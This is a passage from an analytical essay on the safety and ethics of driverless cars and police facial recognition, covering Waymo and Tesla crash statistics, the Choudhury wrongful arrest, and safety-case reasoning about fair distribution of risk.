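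### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers have published their own comparisons with human drivers in peer-reviewed journals. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises one covering about 56 million driverless miles, in which there were 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries than would be expected with human drivers. Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The company counts every crash involving one of its cars, whoever was at fault, and uses police records to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. We calculated the first two rows below from Waymo's published rates and differences.

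| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo has an interest in the result, and its estimate of how often human drivers would have had injury crashes can be challenged in several ways. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. This probably helps to explain why it finds 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, where IIHS found only 35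 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds. But even if we halved Waymo's estimate for human drivers there, its own rate would still be 80 per cent lower.

A more basic objection is that the average human driver is a low standard. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics say that comparing new cars full of sensors with old cars and distracted drivers mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 90 per cent fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021. This answers the objection about old cars but not the one about distracted or drunk drivers, since nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. If their rate of injury crashes were half the average, Waymo's would still be 48 per cent lower than theirs,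 even without the correction for unreported crashes.

Finally, a robotaxi has no driver and is sometimes empty, so there are fewer people inside to hurt. This cannot explain much of the gap, because crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82 per cent, and Waymo's airbags inflate even when the car is empty.

### Tesla in Austin

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. Its cars had 14 crashes in about the first seven months, two of which caused minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by those 14 crashes and got one crash every 57,000 miles, or about 17.5 per million miles. This is more than four times the human rate of 4.06, but it includes every crash that Tesla reported. If only 22 per cent were serious enough for a reasonable person to report,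 as IIHS found for earlier robotaxi crashes, Tesla's rate would be about 3.9, close to the human rate.

The right share is probably higher, because companies no longer have to report the most trivial incidents. If half of Tesla's crashes qualified, its rate would be about twice that of human drivers. The record is too short to determine which figure is more accurate.

The crash record covers human driving as well as software. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that in at least two of the crashes, a remote operator was driving while a safety monitor sat at the wheel. One operator drove over a kerb into a metal fence, and the other hit a barricade at a construction site.

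Between mid-June and mid-July 2026, Tesla reported two crashes in Texas, and in both a human driver hit a stationary Tesla, according to EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026). In September it launched the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in two months. Four happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 kilometres an hour, while the two that injured people happened in high-speed trials with a test driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. We can't calculate a crash rate for either period without the mileage. On the day of the launch, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards, not into how it drives, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab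 FMVSS Certification* (2026).

### How far a fleet must drive

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to show that a fleet causes fewer of them. Suppose a fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, who have r fatal crashes per kilometre. The chance that it covers a distance d without a fatal crash is e^(−r × d). If we want to be 99 per cent confident that the fleet is safer, it must drive so far without one that this chance falls to 1 per cent:

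distance = −ln(1 − confidence) ÷ human rate

Goodall put the distance at 482 million kilometres, or about 300 million miles. Since −ln(0.01) is 4.605, his figure implies a human rate of about 0.96 fatal crashes per 100 million kilometres. The same formula gives much shorter distances for injuries, using Waymo's estimates for human drivers in its cities:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without an event |
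|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 1.2 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 22 million |
| Death | 0.015 | 300 million |

Waymo's 271 million miles are 437 million kilometres. The total had grown by 50 million miles since the company's previous report, so it has probably passed Goodall's distance by now. But the formula applies only to a fleet with no fatal crash. The news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where a passing car hit and killed him. This crash has to count even if the Waymo did nothing wrong, because the human figures also include crashes in which the other party was at fault.

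One fatal crash raises the required distance to about 430 million miles. At Goodall's rate, human drivers would average about four fatal crashes in 271 million miles, but would have one or none about 8 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging but could be chance, and Goodall's rate may not be right for city streets. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to make a statistical claim about deaths.

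Waymo's cars almost certainly injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do, and they probably kill fewer, though the evidence on deaths is indirect. They had three crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58, a difference too large to plausibly be luck. Most things that make a car less likely to seriously injure people should also make it less likely to kill them. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

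### Whether some road users lose

Patrick Lin objected that a fall in total deaths might leave one group, such as cyclists, worse off. This has not happened with Waymo's injury crashes. The reduction relative to human drivers was larger than average for pedestrians and cyclists, and about average for motorcyclists. Together the three groups were involved in 13 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 20 per cent of those expected with human drivers.

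The smallest gain in the table is for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected with human drivers. In most of them another driver probably hit the Waymo, since Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. A little of the benefit to pedestrians may come from sharp braking, which puts some of the risk on the driver behind, though following drivers are still safer behind a Waymo than behind a human driver.

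The objection could still hold for a group that the figures do not count separately. Waymo sorts its crashes into 11 types, and none of them is specific to children, wheelchair users or road workers. Several of the company's worst failures have put children or road workers in danger without hurting anyone.

### Failures without a crash

In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In May 2026 Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets. Its cars also shut down in San Francisco during a power cut. In Austin, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes. Incidents of this kind rarely appear in federal crash data, according to Hawkins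 (2026) in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. Earlier, in August 2023, cars run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, also blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, days after the state had let the company expand, according to a paper by the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

The most serious case, which is still developing, began on 18 May 2026, when seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company suspended freeway trips, recalled all 3,871 of its cars to change their software, and began to restore the trips at the end of July. On 5 November three cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state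 freeways*. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that the police were holding the traffic while someone removed debris, and that several officers had to block the Waymo with their cars.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips everywhere else. It pointed out that nobody had been hurt in the construction zones and that no car had hit anything. Crash statistics miss such events because they involve no collision or injury. The recall after the May incidents covered cars that had failed to recognise closures in Arizona as well as California, yet the federal crash data contained no Waymo incident connected with freeway construction in Phoenix.

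The lack of injuries is also only limited evidence that the cars posed little danger. At least ten cars entered closed lanes in May and November. If each of the ten had had a 1 in 4 chance of injuring somebody, the chance of no injuries would still have been about 6 per cent.

### Skill, rules and moral judgement

These failures could have different causes. The software may lack the skill to judge what is in front of it or what will happen next. It may recognise the situation but break a clear rule that applies, or give somebody's interests too little weight where no rule settles the matter. The cause is often hard to tell from outside. A car that passes a school bus may have mistaken it for a parked lorry, or recognised it and applied the law wrongly. Either way, the car didn't need moral judgement, because legislators had already decided that a child's safety matters more than the delay.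 The flooded streets look like a lack of skill, since the depth of standing water is hard to see. So does an earlier fault that caused Waymo cars to drive into chains and gates, for which the company recalled more than 1,200 cars.

The construction zone cases are less clear. In its recall filing, Waymo wrote that its cars might enter the zones by failing to recognise them, which would be a lack of skill, or by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, the software may have detected the cones and still scored the closed lane as the better path. If a lorry ahead slowed suddenly and the car moved between the cones to avoid it, the car would protect its passengers, and perhaps the lorry driver, by endangering anybody working in the closed lane. That is a bad way to distribute risk, but engineers could correct it by increasing the penalty for a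 closed lane in the score for each path, without making the car able to reason about what road workers are owed.

Developers would have to choose how far to raise the penalty that the car's software gives to entering a closed lane. A total ban would stop a car from escaping into an empty closed lane when a lorry was about to crush it from behind. A very high penalty would allow this in an emergency and keep the car out at other times, though the car would still have to recognise the closure.

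The Waymo on Interstate 280 seems to have both failed to follow a rule and lacked skill. Drivers must obey the police, but the car also had to recognise that patrol cars moving slowly across several lanes were a signal to stay back. A human driver who had never seen this before could have copied everyone else, but the Waymo drove past traffic that had already stopped.

Remote assistance and Davnall's emergency stop both rely on a car's ability to stop when it is in difficulty. Stopping usually prevents a collision, but it can also cause harm. A car that stops in front of an ambulance delays care for a patient its sensors cannot detect. In a power cut, hundreds of cars with the same software may stop at once, while most human drivers would find a way through dead traffic lights. Engineers can give cars rules for both situations, such as pulling over for sirens and treating dead lights as stop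 signs. But engineers who treat stopping as harmless make a moral mistake as well as a technical one, because they overlook the people a stationary car can hurt.

A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 raises the question of judgement more directly than any of these incidents. A child ran out from behind a double-parked car, and a Waymo hit the child. The company says that its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and NHTSA said that the injuries were minor. The braking was skilful, and perhaps no human driver could have done better from that speed. But somebody had to decide how fast a car should pass a parked vehicle that might hide a child. At 10 miles an hour the car would probably have stopped in time, but driving that slowly on every such street would make passengers arrive a little later. The same choice between one person's time and another's safety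 arises when a car is behind a cyclist, and engineers make it in advance when they set the weights.

Ordinary engineering has had mixed success with these faults. A recall shows only that a company changed its software, and the change meant to keep Waymo's cars out of freeway construction zones failed within four months. Engineers had foreseen this situation, since it was the one they were trying to fix, and any driver knows to stay out of closed lanes. An advocate of artificial moral agents therefore could not use the failure to show that engineers cannot foresee everything. Nor is it a reason to think that a car that reasoned morally would have done better, because such a car would also have had to recognise the closure. The DMV's ban worked at once, and it is the kind of limit on use that van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommended.

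### Whether safer on average is enough

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state highway safety offices, said people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. He is right about collisions, where headlines can mislead. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year, but only because the company had more cars there, and its accident rate per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

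Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, has argued that dashboards of total crashes can serve as publicity that plays down unusual situations and minor incidents, Infobae reports. Bryan Reimer of MIT argues in Nusca (2026), *What California regulators want from Waymo*, that people expect robots to be better than humans and that driverless cars have to be "magnitudes safer". His argument is partly a prediction about trust, and a city could still save lives with cars that were only a third safer. But people may reasonably demand more of a company that could correct a known fault in thousands of cars than of one careless driver.

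The ban is compatible with Waymo's figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes, though Nusca sets them side by side as if they were hard to reconcile. The figure covers only driving on surface streets. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, and a car that is excellent at junctions may still be dangerous to a road crew at 65 miles an hour. One such crash could kill as many people as human drivers would over all of Waymo's recorded mileage. A regulator therefore cannot wait for a reliable freeway average before acting.

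On the streets where the comparison holds, the average is a good reason to keep the cars running, which was the sound part of the ninth criticism that Goodall discussed. It would take a great many blocked ambulances to outweigh avoiding 55 serious crashes. Suppose that one blocked ambulance in 20 is on its way to a patient whose chance of survival falls by 10 percentage points because of the delay. There would then be, on average, one death for every 200 blocked ambulances. But a car can both avoid pedestrians and get out of an ambulance's way, so nobody has to choose between the two. California has kept most of the benefit and dealt with the worst fault by banning driverless Waymos from freeways but letting them continue on the streets, where they and those in other states make more than half a million trips a week.

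## Field records of police facial recognition

Records of live facial recognition are harder to interpret than records of driverless car crashes, even though some British police forces publish figures for every deployment. A crash usually causes damage that somebody can count, but when a police camera fails to recognise a wanted man, nobody knows that it missed him.

### What the police publish

One of the fullest records is the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which has a row for each deployment in London up to 16 October. On 3 March, for example, officers spent 3 hours and 52 minutes in King Street, Hammersmith, with a watchlist of 17,403 people and a match threshold of 0.64. An estimated 17,661 faces passed the cameras. The software sent 13 alerts, 12 correct and one false. The police arrested seven people, dealt with two in some other way and took no action over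 the other four.

By our count, the record lists 17 confirmed false alerts among about 4.6 million faces, or one in 270,000. The police recorded about 50 other alerts as true, although officers had not confirmed them. Even if all 50 were false, the rate would be about one in 70,000, far below the College of Policing's benchmark of one in 1,000. Some rows contain mistakes. At King's Cross on 16 May, for instance, three alerts led to three arrests, but the police counted none of the alerts as true or false. These mistakes are too small to change the conclusion that London's live cameras rarely flag the wrong person. Older systems did much worse. According to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*, false alerts outnumbered true ones across the country in every year from 2017 to 2020.

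The record has no column for ethnicity, but the force's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 gives some figures. The system produced false alerts for ten people that year. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) says officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten were Black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

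How likely this imbalance is to arise by chance depends on who was walking past, which nobody records. If the software treated everyone alike and half of the people scanned were Black, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people about 5 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent were Black, that would happen only about 1 per cent of the time. So the imbalance is hard to attribute to chance unless Black people made up about half of the crowd. The watchlist could also explain it. False matches usually pair people of the same group, so a watchlist with many Black faces would produce more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the software handled every face equally well.

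### Missed matches and the pause in Essex

A deployment record cannot include the wanted people whom the software missed, because the police do not know they were there. Essex Police suspended its cameras in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias, then revised its procedures and said it was confident it could resume, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. The gap in deployment records matters here because the study behind the pause had found a racial disparity, which the force said was in correct identifications, not false ones.

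Suppose that 100 wanted Black people and 100 wanted white people walk past, and the software recognises 95 of the first group and 80 of the second. Every alert is correct, so the deployment record shows no errors and nobody arrested can complain of mistaken identity. But the software has missed 20 wanted white people and only five wanted Black people, which gives someone who thinks the police should enforce the law evenly a reason to object.

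Biometric Update reports that Essex Police have carried out 22 deployments since resuming, with 353,000 attempted matches. These produced 173 alerts, which led to 143 interventions and 57 arrests, and the force reported no false matches. This is good evidence that false matches are rare, if somebody checked the 30 alerts that officers did not act on. It does not show that the software now recognises wanted people of every group equally well. The force could check this by repeating the National Physical Laboratory's test with volunteers during ordinary deployments.

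### Why arrests per face vary so much

Police forces and their critics both tend to cite arrests. The table uses the Metropolitan Police's annual figures, Biometric Update's figures for Hampshire, Suffolk and Essex, and Wilding and Booth's figures for Thames Valley, from *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*.

| Force | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
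|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | over 3,100 |
| Essex, since resuming | 353,000 | 57 | 6,200 |
| Hampshire, one year | 406,001 | 26 | 15,600 |
| Thames Valley, from December 2025 | about 100,000 | 6 | 16,700 |
| Suffolk, August 2026 | 82,590 | 4 | 20,600 |

Arrests per face scanned vary widely within a single police force, so London's fivefold higher rate does not show that its software is five times as accurate as Hampshire's. Hampshire's results varied almost as much between operations. Four in Southampton produced one arrest for every 6,800 faces, while the other 16 produced one for every 20,300. In London, a deployment in Croydon on 16 January led to 13 arrests from 21,270 faces, and one at Oxford Circus on 12 February led to two from 41,000. The threshold was the same and the watchlists were almost the same length, but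 Croydon had more than 12 times as many arrests per face. The most likely explanation is that a larger share of the people in Croydon that day were on the list.

Some of the arrests had nothing to do with the software. Two of Suffolk's four came from a deployment with no alerts, so the cameras may have contributed to only two arrests in 82,590 faces scanned. Officers who stand in a busy street for several hours will sometimes arrest people anyway. Surrey Police's *Live Facial Recognition* register lists such arrests in a separate column, so they aren't credited to the cameras. In Woking in November 2025, for example, the cameras scanned 8,851 faces without an alert, but officers still made an arrest for rape and theft and dealt with four other thefts.

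A correct alert does not always lead to an arrest. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) says that London's 203 deployments in the year covered by the annual report produced 2,077 alerts. More than half of those alerts did not lead to an arrest. One reason is that the watchlist includes people who are not wanted but must obey court orders. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The software may have identified all 30 correctly, but 27 of them had done nothing for which the police could arrest them. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the police to stop using the cameras, counts 925 people stopped without further action in 2025, compared with 1,130 arrested. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett,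 2026) points out that officers do not have to record such stops.

The number of arrests does not measure benefit either, because it counts all arrests equally though they differ greatly in importance. In Denmark Hill, the cameras flagged a 73-year-old registered sex offender, whom officers found with a six-year-old girl in breach of a court order. In Croydon, they led to the arrest of a 36-year-old woman who had failed to appear in court over an assault in 2004, when she was probably 15. Theft is the most common offence among facial recognition arrests, according to *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026). The Metropolitan Police add that more than 1,000 of their first 1,400 or so arrests ended in a charge or caution, which is more informative than the number of arrests.

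The benefit also depends on whether the police would have found the same people without the cameras. They probably would not have found the woman who had been at large for 20 years any time soon, but they might have found a man who missed a court date last week by going to his home. To measure how many extra arrests the cameras produce for minor warrants, a force could leave a random half of the people wanted on them off its watchlists for three months, then compare how many people from each half it had arrested by any method.

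Cost is another gap in the records. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on live facial recognition for the Metropolitan Police and nationally, told the High Court that, based on officers' hours, an arrest by traditional methods cost 53.9 per cent more than one using the technology. The force confirmed to Wilding that this figure left out the price of the technology and ignored the offences involved. Wilding saw about ten uniformed officers around the van at Hammersmith on a Tuesday in March, probably during the 3 March deployment described above. If all ten stayed throughout, the seven arrests took an average of about five and a half officer hours each. Whether that is good value depends on whom they arrested and what else the officers could have done.

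### Whether fixed cameras cut crime in Croydon

From October 2025 to March 2026, the police used cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at two places in Croydon. They carried out 24 operations and made 173 arrests, or one for every 35 minutes that the cameras were running. In *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition*, the Metropolitan Police also claims that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the same period a year earlier. Offences of violence against women and girls fell by 21 per cent. In June 2026 the force's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, cited these results to support a plan to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by December (Metropolitan Police, *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, 2026).

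A comparison of one place in two periods cannot show that the cameras caused the fall. The police chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and places chosen when crime is unusually high tend to improve afterwards whatever anyone does. Crime may also have been falling elsewhere for other reasons. Each operation put extra officers on the street, which might deter thieves even without the cameras. The police were probably also using facial recognition in the earlier period. The Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* reports 249 facial recognition arrests in the borough since the start of 2024, of which little more than 100 came from the new cameras.

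It is also unclear how the cameras would have had such a large effect. The 173 arrests came at a rate of one every 35 minutes of use, so the cameras ran for about 100 hours in six months, or about 2 per cent of the time. They could still have reduced crime if some of the people arrested had been stealing every day, but that hypothesis needs testing. The police do say that 61 per cent of the offences linked to the arrests were committed in Croydon.

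Wilding looked at an earlier version of the claim, that crime fell 12 per cent in Fairfield ward. Crime had risen in one of the areas immediately around the cameras and in three of the six neighbouring wards. The cameras may have moved some crime to other streets, but three rises in six wards could also be ordinary variation. Wilding does not claim to have shown that the cameras failed.

A better estimate would compare Croydon with similar town centres that had no cameras:

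effect = change in Croydon − change in similar places

If crime had fallen by 8 per cent in the other centres, the effect would be 10.5 − 8 = 2.5 percentage points, about a quarter of the reported fall. This comparison could still mislead if Croydon differed from the other centres in a way that affected crime.

A randomised trial would largely remove that problem. The police could list 20 hotspots, choose ten at random to have cameras for six months, and send the same number of officers to all 20. They would also have to count crime in the surrounding streets, and announce in advance which crimes they would count so that nobody could pick the most favourable category afterwards. The police already plan to install more cameras across London from next year, and they could randomise the order of the sites with little extra effort.

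### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

The most serious documented mistakes have come from retrospective searches. In January 2026, two police officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, while he was working at his parents' home in Southampton. They arrested him for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they handcuffed him in view of his neighbours and took him into custody.

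Thames Valley Police had searched the national database with a security camera picture of the burglar, and the software had suggested Choudhury. His photograph was in the database because of an earlier wrongful arrest in 2021, when he was attacked on a night out in Portsmouth and police took him for a suspect. They later released him without charge. According to Choudhury, the burglar looked about 18, had lighter skin and no beard, and resembled him only in his curly hair.

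Hampshire officers made the arrest for Thames Valley, and Choudhury waited for hours until Thames Valley officers arrived to question him. He says they told him they knew he was not the suspect once they had compared the pictures. The police released him at about two in the morning, after nearly ten hours. He learned only a week later, after he complained, that software had been involved.

Thames Valley Police told him in writing that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". They also said the arrest rested on the investigating officers' own visual assessment, and they deny it was unlawful. He is claiming damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

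The two police statements are compatible. The software can pick the wrong man because it is biased, and an officer can then compare the pictures and accept the match. Suppose one man in 100,000 looks enough like the burglar to convince an officer. An officer who happened to meet such a man near the scene would have good reason to suspect him. But a database of 19 million pictures might contain as many as 190 of these men, and the software is designed to find them. A resemblance is therefore much weaker evidence when the software has searched millions of faces for it. The officer's visual check adds little because it mostly repeats the comparison the software has just made.

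Other information could have corrected the mistake. Choudhury's solicitor lists the warning signs in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested Because of Police* (Gould, 2026): his client lived far from the crime, had no convictions, and had been photographed more than four years before it. Gould represents one side, but police could easily have checked the first two facts before the arrest. Police guidance also says officers should treat a match only as a lead.

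A different kind of error occurred in South Wales, where police paid damages to a Black man whom they had arrested and held for 13 hours after he appeared 32nd in a list of suggested matches for a stalker. The software had rated 31 other faces as more similar, so the officers cannot simply have accepted its top match. A long list gives an officer many chances to find a face that seems right. This weakens the claim that bias poses little risk because people make the final decision, an argument Wilding says police forces used when they lobbied for looser settings.

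Similar arrests have happened in the United States. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, after software matched a blurred security picture with his driving-licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen only the recording then picked him out of six photographs, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, after software suggested her and the victim chose her photograph from a line-up. In both cases the line-up was built around a lookalike, which invites the witness to repeat the software's mistake and so seem to confirm the match. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, its police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a line-up that followed directly from one.

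Such a rule would probably have kept Choudhury out of a cell, because it would require evidence other than his face, and there was none. These cases support the behaviour claim, because software that suggests lookalikes is working as designed, and the police need stricter standards for what it suggests and how they use it. They do not support the reasoning claim, since an officer can check where a man lives without software that understands fairness.

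The Metropolitan Police say nobody has been arrested because of a false alert from their live cameras. One reason may be that an officer at a live deployment meets the person within minutes and can ask who they are. In Choudhury's case, one force judged the pictures and another made the arrest, so hours passed before anyone who knew the case compared his face with the burglar's.

### Audits and the number of unknown cases

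The ICO also found that forces complied with data protection law better in live deployments than in retrospective searches. It completed five audits in the year to August 2026: one covering South Wales and Gwent, and one each for Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The most urgent concerned senior oversight, staff training, records of the personal information police use and share, the source and age of images for retrospective searches, and checks for accuracy and bias.

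The recommendation on images is directly relevant to Choudhury's case, because the software could not have suggested him if the police had deleted his photograph in 2021. Failure to delete photographs is a widespread problem. Merseyside Police have avoided facial recognition because they hold some 300,000 custody photographs that they should already have deleted, according to Biometric Update. But the audits did not cover either of the forces that Choudhury is suing. They also examined procedures rather than outcomes, so a force could accept every recommendation and still not know how many innocent people it had arrested after a match.

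A single well-documented case can prove that a wrongful arrest can happen despite human review, and its details show which safeguards failed. Case reports can't show how often this happens, because that calculation requires knowing how many arrests follow a facial recognition match and how many of those are mistaken. The police publish neither figure.

The known cases are also a poor sample. British police search the national database about 300,000 times a year. Besides the Southampton and South Wales cases, two solicitors told Wilding they were working on other claims. Four wrongful arrests in a year would be one for every 75,000 searches. But Choudhury found out about the software only because he complained. If one victim in 50 complained, four known cases would mean 200 wrongful arrests, or one for every 1,500 searches. Nobody has the evidence to choose between these figures. The police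 could provide it by noting on each custody record whether a facial recognition search led to the arrest, and later whether they had arrested the right person.

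## Safety cases and legal duties

Crash and arrest records for a self-driving car or surveillance system exist only once it is in use. Before then, a company or police force has to argue that the system will behave acceptably, and a regulator or legislature has to decide what counts as a good enough argument.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers in dangerous industries write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a claim, such as "the car detects cyclists early enough to avoid them". The engineers break this into smaller claims about the sensors, the software and the brakes, support each one with evidence such as track tests, and argue that the evidence is sufficient. A critic can challenge a particular step, for example by pointing out that nobody tested the car with a cyclist who had no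 lights.

British law requires the people responsible for such a system to reduce its overall risk to as low as is reasonably practicable. They must adopt a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. Suppose a side-facing radar costs £200 a car and would prevent 0.2 deaths over the life of a fleet of 3,000 cars. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, fitting the whole fleet costs £600,000 and prevents harm worth £400,000. The company would probably still have to fit the radar, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. If the radar cost £20,000 a car, the total cost would be 150 times the benefit, and the company could refuse. The rule therefore depends on two value judgements, about how much preventing a death is worth and how much disproportion is too much.

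### Who bears the remaining risk

Since the rule concerns total risk, a system can satisfy it and still treat some people unfairly. The computer scientists Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, argue that developers who move risk from some people to others must justify the transfer even if the total falls. They imagine a car that causes fewer collisions than human drivers but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it cannot avoid hitting someone.

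Menon and Alexander add in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* that different designs can meet the legal rule and still divide the risk differently. If engineers make the software more sensitive to objects, for example, it will miss fewer cyclists but brake more often for things that are not there, which endangers the driver behind.

Suppose engineers can build any of three designs, none of which they could make safer at a reasonable cost. The invented figures below are serious injuries per 100 million miles.

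| | Human drivers | Passengers first | Equal improvement | Equal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 8 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| People in other vehicles | 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| The car's occupants | 12 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

All three designs satisfy the rule, but the one that puts passengers first injures more cyclists than human drivers do. The other two follow what Menon and Alexander call fairness in improvement, which cuts every risk by the same amount, and fairness in outcome, which brings every risk to the same level. Neither is obviously right, because fairness in improvement preserves the gaps between groups that human drivers happened to produce, and fairness in outcome can mislead when the groups differ in size. If the car meets ten times as many people in other vehicles as on bicycles, four injuries in each group mean that each cyclist faces ten times the risk.

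Menon and Alexander recommend neither approach, but they want developers to state which one they used and why. They also want developers to describe each risk by who is exposed to it, what causes it, and where and when the harm occurs. In their example, a car causes a traffic jam that delays an ambulance several streets away. A safety case that counted only collisions would omit the risk to the patient.

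### One claim and its evidence

Menon and Alexander's template adds moral claims to the usual technical ones. Suppose a company claims that its cars treat cyclists at least as well as human drivers do. The template, adapted to this example, would require the company to support five smaller claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The developers worked honestly and competently. | Audits, and records showing that they followed a professional code |
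| They chose a clear principle that suits the roads where the car will drive. | The relevant laws, a consultation that included cyclists, and reasons for putting a cyclist's safety before a passenger's time |
| They turned the principle into requirements. | Documents that link it to a minimum gap, a maximum passing speed and the weight on harm to cyclists |
| The car meets the requirements. | Track tests, simulations and measurements of the gaps it leaves in supervised driving |
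| The car will go on meeting them. | A plan to measure gaps and injuries after each software update, and to correct any change for the worse |

Injury records would be the most direct evidence for the main claim, but a new company does not have them. Waymo estimates that human drivers have about 0.24 injury crashes involving cyclists per million miles. By the same formula as for deaths, a fleet would have to drive about 19 million miles without injuring a cyclist before we could be 99 per cent confident that it was safer. A company could not cover that distance with a few test cars, so its first safety case must rest on weaker evidence. The company should also state in advance what record would make it withdraw the cars.

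Consent is harder to prove. Menon and Alexander think developers must tell the public how they have traded one risk against another, because people cannot otherwise give informed consent. A company that puts passengers before pedestrians should tell both groups. Menon and Alexander acknowledge that nobody has explicitly consented to the risk from human drivers either. Disclosure is a reasonable demand, but it does not prove consent. A passenger who dislikes the company's policy can take another taxi, while a cyclist can avoid its cars only by staying off the road. Even if the company informed her, and her elected council approved the service, that would not show that she agreed.

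A more serious limitation is that a company could produce an honest and complete case for an unfair car. The template requires developers to justify their principle and to respect human rights law and local expectations, but it lets them choose the principle. Many buyers would choose a car that protected them first. Menon and Alexander also leave a real case study of the template to later work.

Safety cases and legal duties support the claim that self-driving cars and surveillance systems need to behave morally, but not the claim that they need to reason morally. Even when a car moves within its lane to reduce risk, the motive is attributed to its developers.

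### What the law requires of driverless cars

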